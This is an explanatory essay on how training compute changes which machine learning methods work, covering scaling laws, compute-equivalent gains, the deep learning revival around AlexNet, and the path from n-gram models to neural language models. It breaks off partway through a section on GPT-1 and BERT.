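# How Compute Changes Which Machine Learning Ideas Work, and What That Does to Research Judgment

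## What does it mean for an idea's value to depend on compute?

In machine learning, programs acquire a skill from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Researchers compare methods by experiment, and which method does better can depend on compute, the amount of calculation used. One method may do worse than another when both use little compute, but better when both use a lot. Neural networks are the best-known example. Many researchers had set them aside long before these networks came to dominate the field.

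### Training, loss and scaling laws

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, researchers feed it examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it.

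The loss measures a model's error, so lower is better. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, on the right token, and a loss of 1.7 corresponds to about 18%.

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication or addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives an approximation for the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $C \approx 6ND$ FLOP. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP, and computing how to adjust the parameter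 takes about 4 more. By this formula, Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%, whether the starting point was tiny or large. A formula of this kind is a scaling law. Taken literally, theirs would reach zero loss with enough compute, and that cannot be right, because no model can know which of several equally good words a writer will pick. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, worked with a version that has a floor:

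$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

They called $L_\infty$ the irreducible loss and the second term the reducible loss. The irreducible loss estimates the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The derivation in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) makes explicit that this entropy is a property of the text, not of the model. It is less settled why the reducible loss should shrink as a power law. One explanation, from *Effective Frontiers* (2026), is that text contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rare ones, and that extra resources extend the model's coverage further into the tail, where each new pattern reduces the loss by less.

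The most widely used fit comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and split the reducible loss into a term for model size and a term for data:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For Chinchilla's own size and data, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94, only 0.25 above the floor. That difference is small given how poorly the floor is known. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists published estimates of the floor between 1.68 and 2.01 for various collections of web text, and uses 1.9. The formula also extrapolates poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fitted it to small runs and predicted larger ones, with a 50-fold gap in compute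 between the largest run in each group. The formula had fitted the full data well, but its predictions got worse as the gap widened.

Gaps of that size open quickly. Training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to the research institute Epoch AI, whose data for 2010 lists models trained with about $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 model took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen by about half each year since 2023.

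### Compute-equivalent gain

A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers translate it into compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define the compute-equivalent gain as $C'/C$, where $C$ is the compute used to train a model with the new method and $C'$ is the compute the old method needs to perform equally well. A gain of 5 means that the old method needs five times the compute to match the new one, and a gain below 1 means that the new method is worse.

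Davidson and colleagues calculated a single gain for each technique, at whatever scale its inventors had used, and left open how that gain would change with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues study this change by treating the gain as a function of compute. If the gain is the same at every level of compute, the improvement is scale-invariant, and one experiment at any size is enough to measure it. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain grows, shrinks or changes direction with compute.

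Scaling laws make the distinction exact. Suppose two methods share a floor, and that the reducible loss is $a x^{-\alpha}$ for the old one and $b x^{-\beta}$ for the new one, where $x$ is compute. Setting the losses equal and solving gives the gain:

$$G(x) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} x^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

The gain is constant only when the exponents are equal, because $x$ then drops out. The $1/\alpha$ means that a small improvement in loss can be equivalent to a large multiple of compute. If both exponents are 0.05, a 10% lower coefficient is equivalent to about 8 times the compute. At 0.15, roughly the value that the Chinchilla fit implies, it is equivalent to about 2 times.

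### Two methods that cross

Suppose an established method, A, has a reducible loss of $2.0\,x^{-0.03}$ and a new method, B, has a reducible loss of $2.3\,x^{-0.05}$, where $x$ is compute divided by $10^{18}$ FLOP. Both the methods and the numbers are invented. At $x = 1$, B has the higher loss, but its loss falls faster as compute increases.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, A | Reducible loss, B | B compared with A | Compute-equivalent gain of B |
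|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 2.00 | 2.30 | 15% worse | 0.009 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.74 | 1.83 | 5% worse | 0.2 |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.626 | 1.628 | about equal | 0.95 |
| $10^{22}$ | 1.52 | 1.45 | 4% better | 4.4 |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.32 | 1.15 | 13% better | 95 |

A researcher with $10^{18}$ FLOP of compute tries both, finds that B does 15% worse than A, and drops B. She has made no mistake, because A is better for every model she can train, and a paper reporting that B does not help would be accurate.

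The curves cross near $10^{21}$ FLOP, where the two losses differ by less than 0.003. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that loss varies by about 0.02 between training runs that differ only in their random seed. So a researcher working at this scale would get a result determined by chance, and would most likely conclude that B adds complexity with no benefit.

At $10^{24}$ FLOP, a third researcher finds B clearly ahead. Matching it with A would take about $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 95 times as much, and she may well wonder why anyone still uses A. If budgets grow fivefold a year, they go from the first researcher's scale to the crossover in a little over four years, and to the third researcher's scale in between eight and nine. Someone who had run both methods at $10^{18}$ and again at $10^{20}$ could have seen B's deficit shrink from 15% to 5% and guessed that B would overtake A. An experiment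 at a single scale can't show that trend, however careful it is.

The multiple of 95 depends on which of two conventions in the literature is used. Davidson and colleagues fix the compute of the new method and ask how much more the old one needs to match it. Gundlach and colleagues fix the compute of the old method and ask how much less the new one needs. The two answers agree for a scale-invariant improvement, but they differ here, since B reaches the loss that A has at $10^{24}$ FLOP with about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$, a saving of 15 times. Both figures correctly describe the same pair of curves, so anyone comparing multiples from different papers has to check which convention each paper uses. The invented exponents are also rather low, which inflates B's compute advantage. With an exponent of 0.15 for A, a 13% lead in reducible loss at $10^{24}$ would be equivalent to about 2.5 times the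 compute.

### Four ways the value can vary

The gain from an idea can grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, a lower loss that takes more compute. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so the trend was measured only at small scale. Extrapolating from it, they estimate that changes whose benefit depends on scale account for most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023.

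An idea's advantage can also shrink as compute grows. We would expect this of some inductive biases, the assumptions that a designer builds into a method, because a large model with enough data may learn for itself what the assumption supplied. But it is easy to conclude wrongly that an advantage shrinks. An earlier study found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, lose their advantage as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that the study had held the number of training tokens fixed, and so might have understated the advantage. Later studies, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises, found that the advantage grows with compute.

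A gain changes sign when it passes through 1, so that a method that helped starts to harm, or the reverse. (Strictly, the logarithm of the gain changes sign.) Method B is an invented example. Filtering training data may be a real one, though its gain changes in the opposite direction. Forethought cites work in which filtering out low-quality text improved models at small compute, but no filtering was best with enough compute.

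The last possibility is that an idea does nothing below some threshold of compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works by rewarding a language model's correct attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and the researcher samples 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.2%. If it succeeds once in ten tries, the chance is about 81%. The algorithm is the same in both cases. Davidson and colleagues observe more generally that techniques applied after the main training often become effective only once models are large enough. Forethought calls the evidence on reinforcement learning suggestive, and nobody has published a clean curve of its gains against compute.

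Some of these patterns mislead a small-scale researcher more than others. Researchers will still adopt an idea whose gain starts above 1 and grows, though they will underrate it. They will overrate an idea whose gain shrinks. The ideas at risk of disappearing are those that start out harmful or useless. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reserves the term "compute-dependent" for this last group, where the benefit appears only at high compute. He calls an advance "compute-independent" if its benefit appears at small scale and then continues or accelerates. An idea that helps a little at small scale and enormously at large scale is therefore compute-independent in his terms, but Gundlach and colleagues would call it scale-dependent.

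### What changes along with compute

When an idea fails in one decade and works in another, the FLOP count is only one difference between the two attempts.

The most obvious thing that changes along with compute is data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion, so a well-designed large run also uses far more text. By one of their estimates, the optimal number of training tokens is 7.7 billion for a budget of $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and 1.7 trillion for $6.9 \times 10^{23}$. Over that range, a method would start to work whether it had previously failed for lack of examples or for lack of compute. The quality of the text changes as well, and Gundlach and colleagues cite one study that claims a tenfold gain in efficiency from a better dataset alone.

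Hardware affects an idea's value through its memory as well as its speed. Multi-query attention, a variant of the Transformer's central mechanism that needs less memory, appeared in 2019, when researchers tested it mostly on small models that had memory to spare. Its benefits became apparent only as models grew and memory became scarce. When Josephson's team tried it on a model of 165 million parameters, they measured a compute-equivalent gain of 1 for training, which means no gain. Loss per FLOP is the wrong measure for an idea meant to save memory. Software also affects an idea's value. FlashAttention, a faster way to program the same attention calculation, cuts training time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, and better tools for splitting a model across many chips make larger runs feasible.

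Results also depend on tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM with the settings for dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) that a respected 2017 study had recommended. Its loss was 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. The old advice suited small datasets on which models could memorise the examples, but it hurt performance on abundant web text. In recent work, better settings have also considerably narrowed the gap between plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure, and a newer one called Adam, which researchers long believed was inherently better for training Transformers. Tuning itself depends on compute because finding good settings takes many runs, so a laboratory with a larger budget can both train a bigger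 model and tune it better.

A technique that starts from an already trained model also depends on how good that model is. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step, typically helps bigger models more. But better data can improve a base model without more compute, so when a technique starts working on a new base model, extra compute is not necessarily the reason.

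The claim that more compute revived an old idea therefore has to be tested, and the natural test is to rerun the idea at its original compute with modern data, software and tuning. If it now works, it had lacked something other than compute. If it still fails there and succeeds only in a larger run with the same recipe, the case for compute is good. The rival method must get the same treatment, or the comparison will favor whichever method received more attention. Gundlach and colleagues come close to this design. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with the same dataset and tokenizer, and searched for learning rates separately for each architecture across a range of sizes. They still warn that a thorough search for LSTMs might narrow the gap, and point out that the field needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well.

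Researchers have retested few of the failures in the literature this way. Most are single results, obtained with the compute, data and tuning practices of their time, and researchers use these results to judge which ideas are worth another look. If the results depend on compute, what can researchers learn from a past failure?

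## Why did neural networks lose for decades and win in 2012?

Deep neural networks, which have many layers, disappointed researchers in the 1990s, and those who gave up on them had good evidence for doing so. In 2012 a deep network trained with an algorithm from the 1980s won the main object recognition competition by a wide margin. Compute had grown enormously in between, but so had the supply of labelled images, and researchers had also learned to set up networks better, so separating out the effect of compute takes some work.

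### How a layered network learns

A layered network passes its input, such as the brightness of each pixel, through a series of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed curve, called the activation function $f$. Layer $l$ computes $h_l = f(z_l)$, where $z_l = W_l h_{l-1}$ and the weights $W_l$ are parameters.

Training requires knowing how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. Backpropagation calculates this for all the weights at once, working backwards from the output. If $\delta_{l+1}$ is the error signal at one layer, the signal at the layer below is

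$$\delta_l = f'(z_l) \odot W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying unit by unit. The adjustment to a weight is proportional to the error signal at the unit it feeds, times the output of the unit it comes from. Several people invented the method independently, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular.

The formula also shows why depth caused trouble. Going back through a layer of $n$ units multiplies the signal by roughly $s\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the typical slope of the activation function and $\sigma$ is the spread of the random starting weights. The logistic curve, a common activation function at the time, has a slope of at most 0.25. If the whole factor is 0.25, five layers shrink the signal to about a thousandth, and the early layers barely learn.

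### What the evidence favoured

The one clear success came in 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postal digits. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detectors at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer weights. Theirs had 9,760 parameters, learned from 7,291 images in three days on a workstation, and misread 5% of the test digits. Banks later used LeCun's technology to read checks. At one point it read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States, according to an account quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Attempts to use convolutional networks on larger and more complex images went badly.

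The main rival to neural networks was the support vector machine, which compares a new input with stored training examples using a fixed measure of similarity and draws the boundary between classes that leaves the widest margin. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of course slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, gives the standard explanation for its popularity, which is that it worked better, took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had "much fancier theory". It competed with neural networks even at recognizing handwritten digits. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of digits, a support vector machine reached an error rate of 0.56% in 2002, compared with 0.8% for LeCun's convolutional network. Both were trained with extra images made by altering the originals.

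According to Hinton's lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, was confident enough in this verdict to bet in 1995 that nobody would be using big neural networks trained with backpropagation by 2005. He was wrong, as was Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs and had bet that there would be a theory of why these networks worked by 2000.

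In computer vision, most researchers designed features by hand and then trained a simple classifier on those features. Some resistance to neural networks had little to do with results. A leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

### Pretraining one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to make deep networks easier to train. They trained the first layer by itself, without labels, to model the statistics of the images. They then froze it, trained the second layer on its outputs, and repeated the process for each layer above. Finally, they adjusted all the layers together. Each layer already detected something useful, so this last stage only had to make small corrections.

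Their network had an error rate of 1.25% on MNIST without any built-in knowledge of image geometry. The best support vector machine under the same restriction had an error rate of 1.4%, and ordinary backpropagation about 1.5%. The network took about a week to train and beat the support vector machine by only 15 digits in 10,000, but the result persuaded some people that deep networks were worth another try.

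The method was slow for larger networks. Raina, Madhavan and Ng sped it up with graphics processing units (GPUs), which were built for video games and do many simple calculations in parallel. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009) reports speeds up to 70 times those of a dual-core processor. A four-layer network with 100 million parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

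Pretraining also brought neural networks back in speech recognition. Since the 1980s most recognisers had combined a hidden Markov model, which tracks the order of sounds, with Gaussian mixtures, which describe each sound statistically. Around 1990 researchers tried replacing the mixtures with neural networks. Those networks usually had a single hidden layer (one between input and output), and they did not improve results enough to displace the older models. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton tried again with a pretrained network that had four hidden layers of 2,000 units each. *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, slides from a 2015 lecture by Hinton, gives the network's error rate on the TIMIT benchmark as 23.0%. The previous best, 24.4%, had required averaging several models.

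A larger labelled dataset can't explain the improvement on TIMIT, whose recordings date from the 1980s. Compute and pretraining could each explain it, and the result doesn't separate their effects. Understanding AI reports that Hinton's group trained a speech network that year with CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on GPUs.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) did separate them in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They asked whether deep networks trained by backpropagation alone really failed or just needed more training time, and noted that there was no literature on the question. Each attempt would have taken weeks or months on an ordinary processor.

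They used no pretraining and no convolution. Their activation function was a scaled hyperbolic tangent that LeCun had used in 1998. They rotated, stretched and warped the images differently on every pass through the data, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. A GPU ran the training about 40 times faster than a CPU. Their best network had 12 million weights and took 114.5 hours to train, which would have taken about six months on a CPU.

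The largest network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, where the previous best method had misread 39. A difference of four digits could easily be luck. Stronger evidence is that the error rate fell from 0.49% to 0.35% as the networks grew from 1.3 to 12 million weights. A nine-layer network with 8.9 million weights reached only 0.44%, so the improvement didn't come simply from adding layers. A method that the field had dismissed had caught up with rivals that used convolution, pretraining or combinations of several classifiers. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several such networks.

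This shows that pretraining and new activation functions were unnecessary on digits, given enough compute, but not that good starting weights were. Cireşan and colleagues drew their starting weights uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of 0.029, and their activation function has a slope of 1.14 near zero. For a layer of 1,000 units, the earlier estimate of the change in the error signal comes to 1.04, so the signal would have survived many layers, whether or not they chose the weights for that reason.

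### ImageNet and AlexNet

Recognising objects in photographs needed more labelled data than anyone had. Datasets typically held tens of thousands of images. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, set out in 2007 to collect millions, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to help label the images. Paying online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk cut that to two years. The resulting dataset, ImageNet, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010, a yearly competition used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, and support vector machines won the first two years.

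*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, the network that won the third ImageNet competition. It had 60 million parameters in eight layers, five of them convolutional, and trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. The competition counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a system's top five guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

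AlexNet's 15.3% error rate came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the whole ImageNet collection. Averaging five networks without that extra data gave 16.4%, and a single network got 18.2%. Even the single network was eight points better than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

| Network | Parameters | Labelled training images | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time |
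|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | 9,760 | 7,291 | $6 \times 10^{10}$ | 3 days, workstation |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | 12 million | 60,000, distorted afresh on each pass | about $10^{16}$ | 4.8 days, one GPU |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 60 million | 1.2 million | $5 \times 10^{17}$ | 5–6 days, two GPUs |

The compute figures are estimates based on network size and training length, counting 6 FLOP for each multiply-add in a forward pass. All three groups trained their networks for a few days, but in that time AlexNet's GPUs did about 7 million times as much calculation as LeCun's workstation.

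Krizhevsky and colleagues left layer-by-layer pretraining out of AlexNet to simplify their experiments, though they expected it to help. Vision researchers then largely dropped it, a few years after it had made deep networks respectable again. Hinton explained in his 2015 slides that pretraining was no longer necessary because networks could be trained without it, and that its remaining benefit was better generalisation when there were few labelled examples relative to parameters.

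### Compute, labels or better methods?

All entrants in the ImageNet competition had the same labelled images, which makes it a natural test of how much data mattered. On the 2010 test set, that year's winner had an error rate of 28.2%, the best result published before AlexNet was 25.7%, and AlexNet got 17.0%. The million labelled images did little for the older methods but mattered for AlexNet, which overfitted (memorised its training images and did worse on new ones) even with all of them. To control this, Krizhevsky and colleagues used dropout and trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. They wrote that without the copies they would have had to use much smaller networks.

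The best evidence for the contribution of better methods comes from the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who in 2022 rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size as the originals. He then kept the network's size fixed and changed the methods, the amount of data, or both. The table shows the number of errors on 2,007 test digits.

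| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods close to those of 1989 | 82 (4.1%) | 54 (2.7%) |
| Modern methods | 32 (1.6%) | 24 (1.2%) |

Better methods cut the errors by about 60%, more than the additional data did. The biggest single step, from 72 errors to 43, came from shifting the training images by a pixel and training for longer. Together, the method changes almost quadrupled the training time, to what would have been about 12 days on the 1989 workstation. LeCun's group could therefore have achieved most of this improvement at the time if it had known how. Using the extra data would have been harder. With 100 passes over 50,000 images, the network processed 30 times as many examples as in the original run, which would have taken the same workstation about three months.

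Karpathy also found that more passes over the original images, with nothing else changed, barely helped. Extra compute was useful only when it went into training on new examples or training a larger network. The small network also didn't gain from faster chips as a large one would. It trained more slowly on a modern GPU than on the laptop because it was too small to use the GPU's full capacity. GPUs mainly helped large networks, which is why people cite this history as a case of the "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips.

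Some modern methods seem to help little at the scale of 1989. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the rectified linear unit, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, as the most important novelty in their design. In their test, a small convolutional network reached a given training error six times faster with these units than with hyperbolic tangents. Karpathy made the same swap in the 1989 network and got no substantial gain. The two tests are not quite comparable, since one measured speed and the other final error. But a sixfold speedup is only a convenience when training takes 90 seconds, or even three days. Without it, AlexNet's run would have taken about a month, and Krizhevsky and colleagues doubted that they could have experimented with such large networks at all.

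The activation function cut training time by perhaps a factor of six. According to Understanding AI, the GPUs were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor, so the same run without them would have taken well over a year. The other design changes that Krizhevsky and colleagues measured one by one had smaller effects. Normalising the outputs of neighbouring units took 1.2 points off the top-five error, and letting the regions that summarise nearby units overlap took off 0.3. Compute looks like the largest single factor, but it makes no sense to give each cause a percentage of the credit, because the network needed both the data and the compute. A network of AlexNet's size would have memorised a set of only 50,000 labelled photographs, and training it on 1.2 million would have been impractical if it took years.

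Hinton's explanation of why neural networks had lost changed over time. In *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, a talk that predates his 2012 course, he blamed a shortage of labels and the difficulty of finding good weights, and proposed pretraining as a solution to both. In the course, he instead blamed computers that were "thousands of times too slow", labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and networks that were too small and badly initialised. By 2015, he said the computers had been millions of times too slow and the datasets thousands of times too small. He added that "we initialized the weights in a stupid way" and used the wrong activation function.

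Hinton made these judgments in hindsight and had a stake in the idea, and the factors depend on which later success one measures against. Measured against AlexNet, the 7-million-fold gap in compute supports his 2015 figure for computers, but the gap in labelled images is about 165-fold, closer to what he had said in 2012. The 2012 success did not remove the shortage of labels that Hinton had complained of, since Li's team had paid people to produce more of them. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected learning from unlabelled data to become valuable again if computing power grew faster than the supply of labels.

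## How did next-word prediction become a route to general ability?

Predicting the next word of a text needs no human labels, because the text supplies the correct answer. For decades, researchers used next-word predictors as components of speech recognisers and translation programs, to help them choose between candidate sentences. Few expected such a predictor to become a general-purpose system by itself, and as late as 2019 a different design did better on the field's main benchmarks.

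### Counting words

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is by having people guess it letter by letter. In one experiment from his 1951 paper, a reader guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly on the first try. Shannon estimated that someone who has seen the previous 100 letters faces between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the next one. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the uncertainty would be about 4.8 bits.

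He had also described a mechanical way to predict text, which is to count. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it. With one word of context, the probability is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}\,w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where $C$ is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, work through an example with just three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I".

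More context gives better predictions. On newspaper text, Jurafsky and Martin got a perplexity of 170 with one word of context and 109 with two. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

Most good sequences never occur in the training text. "I like" is ordinary English, but it isn't in the three sentences, so the model assigns zero probability to it and to any text that contains it. Longer contexts make the problem worse. Shakespeare's works contain about 885,000 words, and their vocabulary of 29,000 allows $7 \times 10^{17}$ different four-word sequences.

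The linguist Noam Chomsky used this weakness in 1957 to argue against statistical models of grammar. Presumably neither his sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred in English, so a model built on counts would rule out both, although only the first is grammatical. The argument works against raw counts but not against statistics in general. In 2000 Fernando Pereira used newspaper text to train a model that groups words into classes, and it gave Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

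The usual remedy is smoothing, which moves some probability from sequences that occur in the training text to sequences that don't. The simplest version adds one to every count, but this moves far too much. In a set of restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, "to" follows "want" 608 times out of 927, or 66%. With a vocabulary of 1,446 words, adding one to every count lowers this to 609 out of 2,373, or 26%.

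Kneser-Ney smoothing, from 1995, subtracts a small amount from each count and redistributes the freed probability using shorter sequences. It also accounts for how many different words each word follows. "Francisco" may be common in a text, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after anything else. Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, found that a variant of Kneser-Ney consistently beat the other methods they tested. They also found that the amount of training data affected the methods' relative performance more than any other factor.

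### When a crude method nearly caught up

A language model helps a speech recogniser prefer "I will be back soonish" to "I will be bassoon dish", which sounds similar. In statistical machine translation from French, the program looked for the English sentence $e$ that maximises

$$P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

given the French sentence $f$. Estimating $P(f \mid e)$ takes pairs of translated sentences, which are scarce. The language model supplies $P(e)$, and it can learn from any English text.

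*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed that translation quality rose with every increase in training text, up to more than a trillion words. Each doubling of the text improved quality by about the same amount. Academics in the audience worried about their grant applications, and doctoral students worried about their dissertations.

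*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described the method behind such results. They trained on up to 2 trillion tokens with a smoothing method called Stupid Backoff. According to their patent application on the system, the method uses the relative frequency of the full sequence if it occurs in the training text. If not, it drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty, such as 0.4. The results don't add up to 1, so they are scores and not probabilities. Yet the quality of Stupid Backoff approached that of Kneser-Ney as the training data grew.

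This may be because Kneser-Ney's adjustment matters less as counts grow. Suppose it subtracts 0.75 from a count. If a word followed its context 3 times out of 10, its estimated frequency falls from 30% to 22.5%. If it did so 3,000 times out of 10,000, the estimate falls only to about 29.99%. Some sequences are still rare in a dataset of any size, so the gap between the methods may not close completely. On a benchmark with about a billion words, Stupid Backoff had a perplexity of 87.9 and Kneser-Ney 67.6.

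Stupid Backoff, the crude method, also needed much less computation. Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues report in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* that training a Kneser-Ney model on 31 billion words took 400 machines two days, while the largest Stupid Backoff model used 1.8 trillion tokens, almost six doublings more text. A translation team with a fixed number of machines could give up Kneser-Ney's small and shrinking advantage in smoothing for a much larger gain from more data.

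This is an early measured case of a refinement losing its value with scale, but Kneser-Ney later became practical for large datasets. By 2013, better software let Heafield and colleagues build a Kneser-Ney model from 126 billion tokens on one machine in 2.8 days. Adding that model to a strong translation system raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 0.8 points in each of three language pairs. The improvement came from using more text, so it does not show whether Kneser-Ney was still better than Stupid Backoff at that size.

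Refinements based on linguistics did worse. Researchers often improved translation on small datasets by adding grammatical structure, and Google tested the promising ideas at full scale. Saphra and colleagues report that none of the work on syntax or semantics led to a lasting invention, and that Google's statistical system was, in its final form, a table of phrases.

### From counts to neural networks

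An n-gram model treats words as unrelated symbols, so it can't apply what it learns about "cat" to "dog". In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that learned a list of numbers for each word and predicted the next word from the lists for the preceding words. Words with similar uses got similar lists, so the network could give a high probability to a sentence it had never seen. The best n-gram model's perplexity was about 24% higher than the network's on a corpus of about a million words, and about 8% higher on 14 million words of news.

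The neural network's lead was smaller on the larger corpus, but the computation it needed was a stronger reason for scepticism. Although neural networks did better than n-gram models when both had the same text, an n-gram model could use vastly more text on the same computers. The news model took about three weeks on 40 processors to make only five passes through its text. Four years later, Google was counting n-grams in a corpus more than 100,000 times as large.

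Recurrent networks, which update an internal state as they read each word, removed the fixed limit on context. In 2010 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used them to cut word errors on a newspaper speech task by about 18%, compared with an n-gram model trained on the same amount of data. They considered neural language models better than n-grams in every respect except the computation needed for training. Better hardware reduced that disadvantage. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) lists a recurrent network with a perplexity of 51.3 on the billion-word benchmark, well below that of a Kneser-Ney n-gram model. In 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google lowered the single-model figure to 30.0 with a large LSTM trained for three weeks on 32 GPUs.

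Jurafsky and Martin caution that lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on a task people care about. The first striking sign that a predictor had learned something beyond prediction came in 2017, when Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Training took a month on four GPUs. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the network was trained without sentiment labels. A simple classifier that used the network's state as input scored 91.8% on a standard test of sentiment in film reviews, compared with 90.2% for the previous best. The result was narrow, since the network was trained only on product reviews and the test also used reviews.

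### GPT-1 and BERT

Why should a predictor learn anything about sentiment? One answer comes from Wei and Chung, in *Stanford CS25*, where Jason Wei describes next-word prediction as a huge collection of tasks. To continue "The capital of Azerbaijan is", a model needs geography. A film review that ends "The movie was" calls for a judgment of sentiment, and an answer key in arithmetic calls for arithmetic. The overall loss is then a weighted sum,

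$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k$$

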